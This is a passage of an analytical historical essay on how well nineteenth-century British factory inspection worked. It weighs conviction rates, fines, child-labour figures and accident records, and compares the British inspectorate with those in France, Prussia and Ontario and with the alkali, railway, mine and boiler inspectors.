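Historians judge enforcement mainly from records of prosecutions, accidents and the number of children in the mills, because nobody in the nineteenth century counted the offences that factory inspectors missed. These records point to different answers, and the answer can also depend on how one counts.

### What a conviction rate measures

Hutchins and Harrison blamed the magistrates for much of the early law's failure. But in 1984 the historian A. E. Peacock argued from the prosecution records of 1833 to 1855 that magistrates convicted in most cases. In *Success or failure* (1985), Bartrip questioned whether prosecution had succeeded, and in *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts* (1985), Nardinelli suggested an explanation for the successes. Peacock replied in *Factory Act Prosecutions* (1985) by asking whether there was "a hidden consensus". Historians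 still disagree about whether the courts applied the Acts impartially.

A high conviction rate may mean that magistrates were fair, or only that inspectors brought the cases they expected to win. Suppose an inspector finds 100 offences in a year. In 40 of them he saw the child at the machine himself, and the local magistrates will convict in 90 per cent of these cases. The other 60 depend on the word of a frightened worker, and the magistrates will convict in 30 per cent. If he prosecutes every offence, he wins 54 cases, a conviction rate of 54 per cent. If he prosecutes only the 40 strong cases, his rate rises to 90 per cent, although the magistrates are just as hostile and he wins 36 cases, 18 fewer than before.

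These numbers are invented, but inspectors did have reasons to choose safe cases. Going to court took time away from visits, and every owner in the district could learn from a dismissal what he could get away with. Horner stopped prosecuting relays in one division after its magistrates had dismissed the same case three times. Magistrates that hostile soon drop out of the statistics, because inspectors stop bringing cases to them. Inspectors could also face criticism for losing. In UK Parliament's *HC Deb 30 August 1895 vol 36 cc1241-2*, an MP asked the Home Secretary what percentage of prosecutions failed, and how far an inspector was responsible for those a magistrate considered vexatious.

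The conviction rate also depends on what one counts as a case. The National Archives' *Reports of Inspectors of Factories (1863)* reproduces a page of prosecutions from 1862 that lists six occupiers, five from South Wales and Monmouthshire and one from Burnley. Five of the six paid a fine, a conviction rate of 83 per cent. But the charges concerned 22 workers, and the inspectors seem to have brought a separate case for each. They withdrew 17 of these cases when the occupiers agreed to pay costs, so only 23 per cent ended in a fine. For example, William Llewellyn, who had a mill near Neath, kept three young people and two children at work after six in the evening. He paid a fine of £2 on one charge, and the inspector withdrew the other four.

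The magistrates acquitted no one in the cases on the page. The fines totalled £8 and the costs £11 8s 3d, so these occupiers paid more in costs than in fines. The Burnley occupier paid the largest fine, £3, for employing two young people without surgeons' certificates. Even in that case, the inspector dropped one of two summonses "in consideration of the state of trade", at a time when the American Civil War was severely limiting Lancashire's cotton supply.

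Six occupiers are far too few to give a national rate. But their cases suggest how Peacock and the older historians could both be right, because magistrates could convict often and still fine lightly. Magistrates probably convicted most readily when the law was clear and the inspector had seen the offence himself. Relay cases met neither condition, and in 1849 the magistrates supported Horner in only one prosecution out of seven.

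### Was persuasion a policy or a surrender?

Inspectors dealt with most offences by warning the owner, and historians disagree about the effect. The sociologist W. G. Carson argued that these warnings changed what people thought an offence was. In his account, so many respectable manufacturers broke the Acts that inspectors came to treat violations as lapses to correct, and breaking factory law became an accepted part of running a business, which he called the "conventionalization" of factory crime. Peter Bartrip and P. T. Fenn replied in 1980 that persuasion was a rational use of a very small staff, because an official with hundreds of mills to watch could correct more offences by talking to owners than by taking a few of them to court.

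In *Making The Workplace 'Safe' in Capitalism*, Tucker (1988) tests a similar defence for Ontario, Canada. The province's Factory Act, in force from 1886, allowed a fine of up to $500 or a year in prison for keeping a dangerous factory, but inspectors rarely used these powers. Tucker agrees that the province gave them far too few resources, but doesn't think that explains their behaviour. Many of them believed that careless workers caused most accidents, that employers took their responsibilities seriously, and that workers and employers wanted the same thing. They therefore tended to accept whatever was normal in an industry, even when plainly dangerous, and to try to persuade employers who fell below that standard to meet it.

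A shortage of staff was not the whole explanation, because British inspectors with similar resources behaved differently. Horner and James Stuart had the same powers, but Horner prosecuted freely in Lancashire while Stuart preferred "remonstrances" in Scotland. The history of the overhead shafts also fits Tucker's account. For nine years the inspectors left high shafts largely alone, as the owners wished, and they changed course in 1854 after a rebuke from Lord Palmerston. They did so without many more men, since the whole staff grew only from 19 to 22 between 1845 and 1864.

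Bartrip and Fenn are more convincing on everyday breaches such as a badly kept register, where a warning took little effort and a prosecution might have brought a £1 fine. Carson and Tucker are more convincing on dangers that the whole trade regarded as normal. Persuasion works poorly against those dangers because an owner who sees his neighbours doing the same thing has no reason to think he is at fault.

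The withdrawn cases of 1862 were a compromise between the two methods. The occupier had to appear in court and pay something, and the inspector avoided arguing over every child. But this also kept the penalty low for occupiers whose offences involved several workers.

### Did it pay to break the law?

An owner who thought only about money would compare his gain from an offence with the expected penalty. The expected penalty is the chance that an inspector detects the offence, times the chance that magistrates convict, times the fine and costs.

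Wages give a rough idea of what a mill gained by breaking the law. By 1837–38 a child old enough to work a full day earned 4s 8d a week, up from 2s 2d. A mill that passed off a twelve-year-old as thirteen and paid the old wage would save 2s 6d a week, although the parents could demand a share of this. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) gives later wages from Quarry Bank, the Greg family's cotton mill in Cheshire. In 1851 the mill paid 1s 3d a week to half-timers, children who worked the half day that the 1844 Act allowed, and 2s 6d to children starting full-time work. A mill that secretly kept a half-timer all day on half pay would save 1s 3d a week.

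For the 1830s, the penalty in the table is the usual £1 fine plus the 17s in costs that the Ashworths paid per conviction in 1837. For the later period, it is the average that the six occupiers of 1862 paid in fines and costs, mostly for employing people in the evening or on Saturday afternoon. No one knows how likely offenders were to be caught, so the table assumes that inspectors caught half of them in a year and that magistrates convicted three-quarters of those caught. Both figures are guesses, and the first is probably too high.

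| | Late 1830s | 1850s and early 1860s |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per child per week | 2s 6d | 1s 3d |
| Saving per child over fifty weeks | £6 5s | £3 2s 6d |
| Fine and costs on conviction | £1 17s | £3 4s 8d |
| Expected penalty per year (½ × ¾ × fine and costs) | 14s | £1 4s |
| Convictions a year needed to cancel the saving on ten children | 34 | 10 |

The result for the 1830s hardly depends on the guesses. Even if an inspector had caught the owner once a year and the magistrates had always convicted, the owner would still have been £4 8s better off for each child. Large offenders gained the most, because the 1833 Act allowed only one penalty a day for each type of offence. Cawood is therefore right that it was cheaper to pay the fines and keep employing the children. By the later period, one conviction roughly cancelled a year's saving on one child, but a mill with ten such children still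 saved much more than it lost.

A child's wages leave out part of what an owner gained by breaking the law. A spinner needed piecers to keep his machine going, so sending a child home at the legal hour could stop work worth much more than the child's pay. Wages also leave out the shame of appearing in court, which Horner thought was the worst punishment for many owners. That shame would offset some of the gain, but there is no good way to put a price on it.

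Carolyn Tuttle, an economic historian who has surveyed the debate, finds it fairly convincing that the laws did little to deter employers or families. She cites Clark Nardinelli's argument that the small fines amounted to a low tax on employing children. But a low tax does not easily explain why the number of children in the mills fell so quickly once the inspectors began to enforce the Act.

### Did the Acts reduce child labour?

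According to the mill returns that the inspectors collected, about 56,000 children under thirteen worked in textile factories in 1835 and 33,000 in 1838. The table gives two series for their share of the workforce. The first comes from Nardinelli, as quoted by You and Tertzakian. S. J. Chapman calculated the second for his 1904 history of the Lancashire cotton industry, and Tuttle reports it.

| Year | Under-thirteens, all textile factories (Nardinelli) | Under-thirteens (Chapman) |
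|---|---|---|
| 1835 | 15.9% | 13.4% |
| 1838 | 7.9% | 4.7% |
| 1847 | – | 5.8% |
| 1850 | 6.8% | 4.6% |
| 1856 | – | 6.5% |
| 1867 | – | 8.8% |
| 1869 | – | 10.4% |
| 1870 | – | 9.6% |

Both series fall by half or more in three years. Chapman's series then more than doubles between 1850 and 1869, while the inspectorate was growing and the law was getting stricter. Anyone who credits the inspectors with the initial fall also has to explain why the figures later rose.

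Nardinelli (1980), in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts*, attributes most of the decline in child labour to economic change. In his account, child labour was already falling before 1833, as steam replaced water power and better machines needed fewer small helpers. Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, also finds that children's share of the workforce fell significantly before effective legislation. He argues that the first mills relied on children because adults new to factory work were not very productive, and that owners could hire experienced adults once a generation had grown up in the mills.

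These explanations fit a slow decline over several decades, but not a halving in three years. Nardinelli himself estimates that in 1835 children made up about 21 per cent of the workers in water mills and probably no more than 14 per cent in steam mills. If every water mill had switched to steam by 1838, the overall share would have dropped only from about 16 per cent to 14. Even if it had dropped to 11 per cent, his figure for Manchester, it would have stayed well above the 7.9 per cent that the mills reported in 1838. The self-acting mule, a spinning machine that needed less labour, could not have spread fast enough to account for the rest. Nardinelli also notes that the inspectors began enforcing the Act only after they had taken the 1835 count, so the timing suggests that the law caused the drop.

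Part of the reported fall may not have been real, because owners filled in the returns, and one who was passing off a twelve-year-old as thirteen would have counted the child as thirteen. But the wages of children old enough to work a full day more than doubled in the same period. If owners could have used younger children freely, they would have had no reason to pay so much more for older ones. Trade was good in the mid-1830s, which would have raised wages anyway, though probably not by that much. The law did affect whom the mills hired, even though the expected fine was small. Many owners may have obeyed because it was the law, or decided that employing young children wasn't worth the trouble of certificates, registers and schooling.

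You and Tertzakian challenge the returns. They took the names of half-timers from the age certificates and school registers of Quarry Bank and of the Strutt family's cotton mills in Derbyshire, then looked for them in the 1851 census. The census listed an occupation for only about two-thirds. If it missed working children at that rate throughout the cotton industry, about 58,000 children under thirteen worked in textiles in 1851, or 72,000 if it missed them at that rate in all textiles. Either figure would exceed the number the mills reported in 1835, and You and Tertzakian conclude that the Acts did not reduce children's factory employment quickly or effectively.

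Their work on the census is careful, and a second calculation from the wage books at Quarry Bank gives a similar total for cotton. The comparison with 1835 is weaker. The mill returns covered only factories, but the census recorded occupations, so its textile workers may include children who worked at home or in shops outside the Acts. The industry had also grown greatly by 1851, so the same number of children would have been a smaller share of the workforce.

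The Strutt records cover a single firm. Children made up 17.9 per cent of its workers in March 1838, 22 per cent in 1841 and 11.5 per cent in 1844. The number of children then remained steady until about 1860. This pattern is very different from the national one, but the Strutts ran an unusually large business. You and Tertzakian point out that a big firm could more easily set up a school and organise two shifts of children. Both sets of figures could be right if small mills dismissed their child workers while the Strutts kept theirs.

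The number of children employed is a poor test of the Factory Acts, because Parliament limited children's hours rather than trying to remove them from the mills. In 1844 it lowered the minimum age from nine to eight. A mill that obeyed the half-time rule needed two children to cover a day that one had worked before, so good enforcement could have increased the number employed. This may explain part of the rise in Chapman's series.

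Total hours are a better measure. If the 56,000 children of 1835 each worked twelve hours a day, their daily total was 672,000 hours. By You and Tertzakian's highest estimate, mills employed 72,000 children in 1851. At the legal six and a half hours each, they would have worked 468,000 hours a day, 30 per cent less. The lower estimate of 58,000 children gives a reduction of 44 per cent. The comparison is rough, partly because the 1851 figures leave out Scotland and Ireland, and it assumes that mills kept to the half day. Quarry Bank probably did, since it paid half-timers exactly half the full-time starting wage and recorded their attendance at school, but less scrupulous mills kept fewer records.

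Technology moved children to other tasks as well as replacing them. In 1851, Quarry Bank's 36 half-timers worked in winding, carding and mule spinning. None worked in the rooms with throstles, continuous spinning machines that by then broke fewer threads. *Child labour in cotton factories during the Industrial Revolution* (You and Tertzakian, 2026) describes a new study of both firms' wage books, which will compare children's earnings with adults' over time. The study should be a better test of whether rising wages or better machines reduced the demand for children.

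Families paid attention to the law's details. An 1874 Act raised the minimum age to ten but exempted children who had started work before 1875. Nardinelli notes that child employment jumped in 1874, because many parents sent their children to the mills early to qualify for the exemption.

### Steam mills and water mills

In *Factory Regulation* (1977), Marvel argued that the 1833 Act helped large steam-powered mills at the expense of small water-powered ones. A water mill had to stop when the stream ran too low or too high, and its owner made up the lost time with longer days. Steam mills ran more regularly, so a limit on hours hurt them less. Water mills were also at a disadvantage because, according to Nardinelli's evidence, children's share of the workforce was at least 1.5 times as high there as in steam mills.

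Some of the evidence supports Marvel. The commissioners of 1833 noticed that the owners keenest on inspection wanted their competitors to work shorter hours. Toms and Shepherd (2017), in *Accounting and social conflict*, find that cotton manufacturers divided over regulation partly according to their machinery and costs. Both sides gave Parliament figures on how shorter hours would affect profits, and each chose cost assumptions that made the effect look larger or smaller. Some of the reformers' leaders were mill owners, so opponents of the law were not the only side with access to business accounts.

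Robert Hyde Greg is an awkward case for the theory. His family firm was one of the largest in the cotton industry, and he helped lead the owners' campaign against Horner. Marvel's argument about size implies that Greg would support regulation, but Quarry Bank was powered by the River Bollin, which would make him an opponent. In any case, the dispute by 1855 was about shafts, which were as dangerous in steam mills as in water mills.

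If Marvel is right, some of the improvement credited to inspectors came from the closure of the worst mills. An older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, says that the small mills and water mills were the worst in every respect and were already dying out when the commission toured the textile districts in 1833. The Act may have sped up their closure by raising their costs, even if no inspector caught them breaking it. The closures would still have benefited the children, provided they did not move to workshops that no inspector visited.

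Rivalry between firms may also explain why factory owners never united against inspection in its first twenty years, since an owner who obeyed the law gained when an inspector visited a competitor who broke it.

### Accidents and employers' liability

Accident figures are even less reliable. Bartrip (1983), in *State Intervention in Mid-Nineteenth Century Britain*, warns that the figures changed with reporting practice, and that nobody can separate the effect of a law from those of safer machines, better medicine and changing attitudes to human life. In 1859, for example, Horner's successors proposed to stop the reporting of minor accidents, which would have lowered the recorded total without preventing any injuries. A stricter inspector could raise the total, because his mills would report accidents that others did not.

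Records of dangerous machinery avoid some of these problems. The US Department of Labor's *Inspection, Enforcement, Compliance* describes an American state where inspectors made 250 inspections in 1887 and almost 2,000 in 1905. They found violations in about half of the factories inspected between 1887 and 1895, and in 18 per cent between 1897 and 1905. They issued 1.09 orders to guard machinery per factory in 1890, but the rate had fallen to 0.05 by 1905.

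These figures probably reflect some success by inspectors, but inspectors may also have begun with the worst factories and reached the better ones later. In 1907 an investigator observed that machine makers now fitted guards to most new machinery before selling it. The law may have encouraged this, but factories would have become safer as they replaced old machines even without inspections. The US Department of Labor's *Critique of State Action* reports that even critics of the state factory laws admitted that the laws' benefits were hard to measure.

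A rival explanation is that workplaces became safer mainly because of the cost of compensating injured workers. Under nineteenth-century law in Britain and North America, these workers often got nothing. An American employer could avoid paying by showing that the worker had accepted the risk, had been partly at fault, or had been injured because of a fellow employee's mistake. According to *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, surveys from around 1900 found that only about half of the workers killed on the job, or their families, recovered anything. Preventing an accident could therefore easily cost an employer more than letting it happen.

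Workers' compensation laws changed this by making employers pay for injuries at work without proof of negligence. Parliament passed such a law for several dangerous industries in 1897. Wisconsin started its system in 1911, and the US Department of Labor's *Progressive Ideas* counts 46 American jurisdictions with such a system by 1921. The Roots of Progress' *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally* tells this history for general readers.

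The most direct evidence comes from Ontario. *Improving Workplace Safety in the Ontario Manufacturing Industry, 1914–1939* finds that safety standards and factory inspection failed to reduce accident rates there. In its account, compensation gave employers a financial reason to invest in safety, and they set up organisations to do so. This makes sense as deterrence, because a fine depends on an inspector's visit and a magistrate's decision, while an injured worker has a strong reason to report the injury and claim the money. The employer also knows his machines better than any inspector and can look for the cheapest way to make them safe.

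But Ontario's inspectors rarely prosecuted, so their failure does not prove that stricter inspection would have failed. Compensation did not end workplace injuries either. Tucker notes that workers in the province filed more than 426,880 claims in 1985, after decades of compensation, although the workforce was far larger by then and many injuries must have been slight. *The Irony of Reform* (Fishback, 2006) recounts that US states began regulating safety in 1869 and that most adopted compensation laws in the 1910s. The two systems then operated together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

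Compensation works best when an injury is sudden and plainly comes from work. It would have done little for a child who worked twelve hours instead of nine, so there was no comparable alternative to inspection for limiting children's hours. The harm from long hours built up slowly, no one could trace it to a particular mill, and the parents who might have claimed had often agreed to the hours.

### Which measure to trust

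The conviction record supports only the claim that inspectors usually won when they chose their cases well. The fines suggest that deterrence was weak, especially before 1844. The mill returns are good evidence that the law changed whom owners hired in the late 1830s, but much weaker evidence of how many hours the children they employed worked. Accident figures are not enough to determine how much inspection achieved.

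Prosecutions show how much difference inspectors made. Six years after the 1819 Act, which relied on magistrates and informers, Hobhouse could cite only two prosecutions. Horner began proceedings against 114 owners in his first five weeks as an inspector in Lancashire. Magistrates had hardly tried to enforce the earlier Acts, though prosecutions measure enforcement effort rather than whether owners obeyed the law.

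The offences that inspectors complained about also suggest that enforcement deterred some serious overwork. In 1836 Horner was prosecuting owners who worked children for twelve hours and recorded eight. By 1859 he was writing about owners who ran their mills ten minutes late and posted a lookout. Owners who took such care over ten minutes probably thought they couldn't get away with four hours. Serious overwork had not disappeared, however, as the evening cases of 1862 show, and inspectors could complain only about what they found.

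## Did inspectorates built differently do better?

Britain's factory inspectors were salaried generalists who worked for central government. Other countries, and other British departments, tried unpaid inspectors, political nominees, scientists, army engineers and private firms. These comparisons are imperfect because each inspectorate also had its own law and industry, but together they give some idea of which parts of the British design mattered.

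### Unpaid inspectors in France, optional ones in Prussia

France's first child labour law, passed in 1841, covered workplaces that used mechanical power or had more than twenty workers. It set a minimum age of eight and limited children under twelve to eight hours a day. The government left enforcement to unpaid local commissions, many of whose members were manufacturers, retired manufacturers or their friends. The commissions inspected little and prosecuted very few owners.

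In 1874 the French parliament raised the minimum working age to twelve, with exceptions, and created posts for fifteen salaried inspectors to cover the country. Local councils could pay for more, but most did not. In 1892 parliament put the whole service on the state's payroll, and candidates then had to pass a competitive examination.

Britain took 31 years to move from unpaid visitors to salaried inspectors, and France took 33. Because unpaid inspection also failed in France, it is less likely that the British scheme of 1802 failed only because the magistrates were unusually idle. The French case is weaker evidence that paying inspectors helped, because the 1874 law that introduced salaries also changed the age limits, and its fifteen officials could visit only a small share of the workplaces.

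Prussia limited children's factory work in 1839 and left enforcement to the local police and schools. A law of 1853 allowed the government to appoint factory inspectors where it saw a need, but it did so in only three industrial districts. In 1878 an imperial law finally required every German state to have them. As long as inspection was optional, an official who wanted to avoid a quarrel with local manufacturers could decide that his district didn't need it. British local authorities did much the same with workshops after 1867.

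### Inspectors chosen by politicians

Ontario borrowed much of its Factory Act from Britain, but its ministers chose the first inspectors with both employers and workers in mind. According to Tucker, manufacturers feared that a single inspector would be a labour man, while the Toronto unions wanted many local inspectors whom workers trusted. In 1887 the government appointed three men and gave each a district.

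| Inspector | Background | Factories he found in 1888 | Charges he brought, 1888–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Barber | Manufacturer | 375 | 3 |
| James Brown | Mechanic and trade unionist | 224 | 31 |
| O. A. Rocque | Former Ottawa alderman | Not reported | 1 |

The three inspectors worked under the same Act and the same ministers, for the same salary. Yet Brown brought about seventeen times as many charges as Barber, relative to the number of factories in each man's district in 1888. The courts convicted in 20 of the 35 cases and acquitted outright in only three, so hostile courts cannot explain why Brown's colleagues brought so few. But even Brown rarely prosecuted over dangerous conditions. In those years the inspectors recorded 207 deaths and 2,632 serious injuries, yet only two of the 35 charges concerned general health and safety rules. The known prosecutions after accidents were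 for employing a child who was too young or had no age certificate, or for failing to report the injury.

Barber was one of the inspectors who blamed accidents on careless workers. He quoted a British inspector who had blamed people's "love for amusement, their inattention, their recklessness", so Ontario took opinions about accidents from Britain as well as law. Brown blamed long hours, piecework and the speeding up of machines. The two men also disagreed about what the Act required. In 1899 the metal polishers' union complained about dust in Toronto workshops. Barber found nothing that would have made him act without a complaint. Brown had not previously insisted on a fan where only one machine was running, but he changed his mind after meeting the union. Peter Bryce, secretary of the provincial health board, inspected the shops and agreed with Brown.

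A similar complaint from Brantford, in Barber's district, took 21 months to produce an order. Barber told the minister, perhaps correctly, that the union wanted to annoy a firm that refused to recognise it, but the dust was harmful regardless of the union's motive.

Tucker concludes that persuasion, as most of Ontario's inspectors practised it, closely resembled capture. His evidence that an inspector's background affected enforcement is good, although three men are a small sample and Brown's district may have had more offenders. Tucker considers the accident records too crude to compare, so it is unknown whether workers in Brown's district were any safer. The case also qualifies the British finding of the 1850s that people familiar with factories made the worst sub-inspectors, since Barber and Brown both knew industry, but Barber as an employer and Brown as a worker.

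American states gave their governors more direct control. Massachusetts passed the first general factory inspection law in the United States in 1877 and soon gave the work to its state police, whom the governor appointed. In Illinois, Governor John Peter Altgeld made the socialist campaigner Florence Kelley chief factory inspector in 1893. She had pressed for the law she would now enforce, which banned factory work by children under fourteen and limited women to eight hours a day. When the public prosecutor in Chicago showed no interest in her cases, she studied law so she could handle them herself.

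In 1895 the Illinois Supreme Court struck down the eight-hour limit. Altgeld lost the next election, and in 1897 his successor replaced Kelley with a man who had long worked for a glass company that employed many children. Political appointment gave Illinois a far more determined inspector than an examination probably would have, but it also made her job depend on Altgeld staying in office. Horner, by contrast, had kept his post through several changes of government in London.

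### Chemists in the alkali works

Victorian makers of glass, soap and textiles needed alkali, chiefly sodium carbonate. The Leblanc process, the usual way of making it from salt, gave off hydrochloric acid gas, which killed crops and trees for miles around. The Alkali Act of 1863 required every works to condense at least 95 per cent of this gas. The Board of Trade appointed a chemist, Robert Angus Smith, with four sub-inspectors under him, to enforce the Act.

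Emissions fell quickly. According to Hansard, Lord Derby told the House of Lords in May 1865 that some works had let 40 per cent of the gas escape when inspection began, and that 16 per cent had been very common. Within a year the national average was 1.28 per cent, and every works met the legal limit. Derby said that the weekly escape had fallen from 4,000 tons to 43, but he was comparing liquid acid with dry gas. Measured as gas, it fell from about 1,000 tons to 43, or by 96 per cent. Derby had campaigned for the Act, and the figures came from Smith, the inspector whose work they measured. But even if Smith underestimated the remaining gas by half, the improvement was much larger than any the factory inspectors could show in so short a time.

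Smith's team was much better staffed for its workload. His report listed 64 alkali works, about thirteen for each official, while the factory inspectorate of 1833 had about 350 mills for each official. A works that repeatedly broke the law also risked a £100 fine, five times the maximum for a single offence by a mill owner under the 1833 Act.

The chemists could also measure the gas that works released between visits. At first, works could release gas once the inspector had left, just as mill owners could overwork children. The Environmental Chemistry Group's *150th anniversary of the establishment of the Alkali Inspectorate* explains how Alfred Fletcher, a sub-inspector, solved this with a device that drew samples from the flue over several days. Inspectors left it in place and sealed it against tampering. Mill inspectors had no comparable record of when each child left the building.

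The legal standard took longer to get right. An inspector had to know how much gas a works had produced to check that it had condensed 95 per cent of it. In 1874 Parliament added a simpler limit of one-fifth of a grain of acid in each cubic foot of escaping air, which he could check from the chimney alone. But this limit allowed a new kind of evasion, because a works could dilute the gas by letting more air into the flue.

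### How much of the success was due to expertise?

Smith's knowledge was clearly useful. Few works employed a qualified chemist, and Smith reported that owners who thought they were blameless were surprised to learn that they were releasing several times the legal amount. His inspectors showed them how to run their plant better, whereas a generalist could have told them only that they were breaking the law.

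But the task was also unusually easy. In 1836 William Gossage, an alkali manufacturer, had invented a tower that condensed nearly all the gas. One large works had been paying its neighbours £150 a year in damages, so it recovered the £300 cost of its alterations in two years. Some manufacturers also wanted the acid to make chlorine for bleaching. *The Control of Alkali Pollution in St. Helens, 1862–1890* (Hawes, 1995) adds that manufacturers had agreed to the 95 per cent limit before the Act. They had reason to cooperate, because in January 1863 a local court had ruled that a farmer could sue any one of several polluting firms for all of his losses. A higher court overturned that ruling, but only after the inspectors had started work.

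A cheap remedy was not always enough. Laws against coal smoke achieved little, even though better-designed furnaces and careful stoking reduced smoke and saved fuel, and a parliamentary committee heard in 1843 that the equipment could pay for itself within a year. Bokes (2026), in *The regulation of industrial smoke pollution in Victorian Britain*, puts much of the blame on relations between manufacturers and the stokers who fed the furnaces. Employers wanted more careful stoking but were reluctant to pay for it, and they often passed the fines on to the stokers. An acid tower depended much less on one badly paid man's attention, which probably made the alkali inspectors' job easier.

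The inspectors were less successful with the next problem. Works in St Helens, near Liverpool, poured much of the newly condensed acid into a brook, where it mixed with liquid from heaps of sulphurous waste and produced hydrogen sulphide, which people could smell up to eight miles away. The 1863 Act limited one gas from one part of the process, and by meeting that limit the works had made another nuisance worse.

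Critics could blame this failure on the inspectors' closeness to the industry. Before his appointment, Smith had been a consulting chemist with many friends in the chemical trade, according to the Environmental Chemistry Group's *Robert Angus Smith and the pressure for wider and tighter pollution regulation*. He spent summer holidays on a paraffin manufacturer's yacht and preferred advice to prosecution. In 1878 a royal commission found that this leniency had been sensible at first but had gone on too long.

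However, Smith also put pressure on the manufacturers. His first two prosecutions were of St Helens firms, and in 1882 he told the manufacturers that recovering the sulphur from their waste was urgent and warned that the law might have to force them to do it. Hawes gives several other reasons for the failure: the remedies were expensive and unproven, trade was bad, and Smith's superiors at the Local Government Board sometimes ignored his advice. The inspectors also could not prove which firm was responsible for liquid draining from heaps that were decades old. In this case the inspectors' expertise produced both compliance and a close relationship with the manufacturers. That relationship did little harm while obeying the law was cheap, but it probably slowed action once the remedy became expensive.

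St Helens also tried a resident inspector. The town council complained that works released gas at night, when Fletcher was at home in Liverpool, and in the early 1880s it persuaded the Board to station an inspector named Ballard in the town. Smith opposed this because he thought the council wanted someone to lie in wait for offenders, while he believed an inspector's job was to spread good methods. Ballard worked closely with the council's staff, and by 1885 the town's medical officer knew of no acid escapes except accidental ones. The council protested when the Board moved Ballard away two years later. He cannot take all the credit, since the local alkali industry was shrinking by then, but there is no sign that living beside the works made him lenient.

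### Engineers on the railways and in the mines

The railway inspectorate got expertise without hiring from the industry. Its first inspecting officer, appointed in 1840, was Lieutenant-Colonel Sir Frederick Smith of the Royal Engineers, and the LMS Society traces the line of inspecting officers to a Major Rose, who retired in 1988. The army had already trained these men to judge bridges and earthworks, and their careers did not depend on a railway company. The 1840 Act also barred the appointment of anyone who had been a railway director, or held a paid post with a railway company, in the previous year.

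Railway companies had to give a month's notice before opening a line. From 1842 the Board of Trade could postpone the opening if an inspector reported that the line was unsafe. A company with all its capital in an unopened railway earned nothing until it satisfied the inspector, so delay was a far more serious threat than a £1 fine.

Inspectors had much less power over a line that was already running. They could investigate accidents, and companies seem to have welcomed them. The Spectator reported in September 1840 that the directors of one railway had received an investigating officer warmly and offered him every assistance. But under the *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871* (Irish Statute Book), inspectors still could not exercise "any powers of interference in the affairs of any company".

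The railway inspectors' opinions also gained force through precedent. In *The Board of Trade and the regulatory state*, Perri 6 and Heims draw on the historian Parris to describe how inspectors followed their earlier decisions on new lines and accidents until these worked as rules that companies could anticipate. The Board still generally had to go to court to punish a breach. The factory inspectors had lost most of their formal power to make rules in 1844, but the railway inspectors built up a body of rules without ever having had such power.

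The railway model would have been hard to copy in the mills. Inspectors could check fixed structures such as bridges before a new line opened on a known date, but a mill owner could obey the law during an opening inspection and overwork children the next day. The railway inspectorate could also draw on engineers on the government's payroll, which few regulators of a new industry can count on.

The first mines inspector was a generalist. The Act of 1842 banned women and young boys from working underground and provided for an inspector. History of Occupational Safety and Health's *Inspectorates* records that Hugh Tremenheere took up the post in 1843. He was a barrister and former school inspector who studied mining communities and had no authority over the safety of the workings. In 1850, after a series of explosions, Parliament created inspectors who knew mining and could go underground to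 examine ventilation and machinery.

At first, mine inspectors could warn an owner of a danger and report it to the Home Secretary, but they could not order him to remove it. Parliament strengthened their powers in 1855. Recruitment was also more awkward than on the railways, because the people who understood mines best had usually managed them. Governments accepted the risk of bias because someone without mining experience, such as a barrister, could not tell whether a mine was about to explode.

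### Leaving boilers to their owners

Parliament took the opposite approach to the steam boilers that powered factories. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* shows that the factory inspectors had no authority over boilers, although they saw the results of explosions. Owners were using higher pressures than before, and many of the men in charge did not understand them. Some put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure. One factory inspector knew of a twelve-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers under four floors of workers.

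| Decade | Recorded explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1840s | 104 | 209 |
| 1850s | 248 | 486 |
| 1860s | 483 | 710 |

Better recording explains some of the increase in deaths, and the number of boilers was growing. But Bartrip finds that deaths rose faster than the horsepower of stationary engines between about 1840 and 1869.

In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn, who had supported the mill owners over fencing machinery, founded an association in Manchester to inspect its members' boilers. Its inspectors could only advise. Fairbairn wanted to prevent explosions and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". He invited 635 steam users, and 271 joined. Members paid £2 to join and thirty shillings a year for each boiler.

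Many owners did not join because the association paid nothing if an inspected boiler exploded. From 1859 commercial insurers offered inspection with a policy. The association had resisted for years, arguing that insurance would make owners careless, but competition forced it to offer a similar guarantee in 1864.

Insurers had to pay for their inspectors' mistakes, but the sums were often too small to give them much reason to be strict. Many owners insured a boiler for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, just to get a cheap inspection. In the 1860s there were about 48 recorded explosions a year, and witnesses in 1870 put the number of boilers at between 100,000 and 200,000, which gives roughly one explosion a year for every 2,000 to 4,000 boilers. On a £100 policy the insurer's average loss would have been between sixpence and a shilling a year, much less than the thirty shillings that the association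 charged for its inspections. Bartrip reports that insurers sometimes did not think such boilers worth inspecting. The policies also generally did not cover people killed by an explosion, so insurers did not bear the greatest harm.

Private inspectors were competent, and the boilers they checked had a good safety record. That record is partly misleading, because careful owners were the most likely to pay for inspection. In 1870 independent inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 boilers, less than a fifth of the total and perhaps only a tenth.

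Owners chose and paid their inspectors, as AI developers often do with private auditors today, and could overrule them. Many owners refused to stop work long enough for anyone to look inside the boiler, so the insurer had to cancel the policy or settle for an external check. If a boiler failed inspection, the insurer could refuse to renew the policy but could not condemn the boiler. The chairman of one company knew of rejected boilers that had stayed in use, sometimes with disastrous consequences.

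Private inspection also helped to prevent public inspection. In 1869 three MPs introduced a bill for compulsory inspection under the Board of Trade. Directors of a boiler insurance company travelled to London to lobby against it, and the bill was never debated. A select committee then considered the question. Its chairman, John Hick, sat on the committee of Fairbairn's association. In 1871 the select committee rejected compulsory inspection, arguing that preventable explosions were too rare to justify it and that it would make owners feel less responsible for safety.

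The second argument has some force, because an owner with an official certificate can blame the inspector when something goes wrong. The committee also proposed a serious alternative, under which the owner of an exploded boiler would have to prove that the cause was beyond his control, and an injured worker would no longer lose his claim because a fellow worker had been at fault. Parliament did not pass the resulting bill, so owners faced neither compulsory inspection nor strict liability for another decade. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 provided only for official inquiries after an explosion.

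Deaths fell from 71 a year in the 1860s to 33 a year between 1881 and 1885, though steam power kept growing. Most of the fall came before the 1882 Act could have had any effect. Bartrip suggests several causes, including steel plates, better riveting and private inspection, but nobody can say how much each contributed.

He blames the weakness of private inspection on owners being able to refuse it, and German practice supports him. German states required boiler inspections and let owners' associations carry them out for their members, so careless owners could not opt out even though the inspectors were private.

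### Women and doctors in the factory inspectorate

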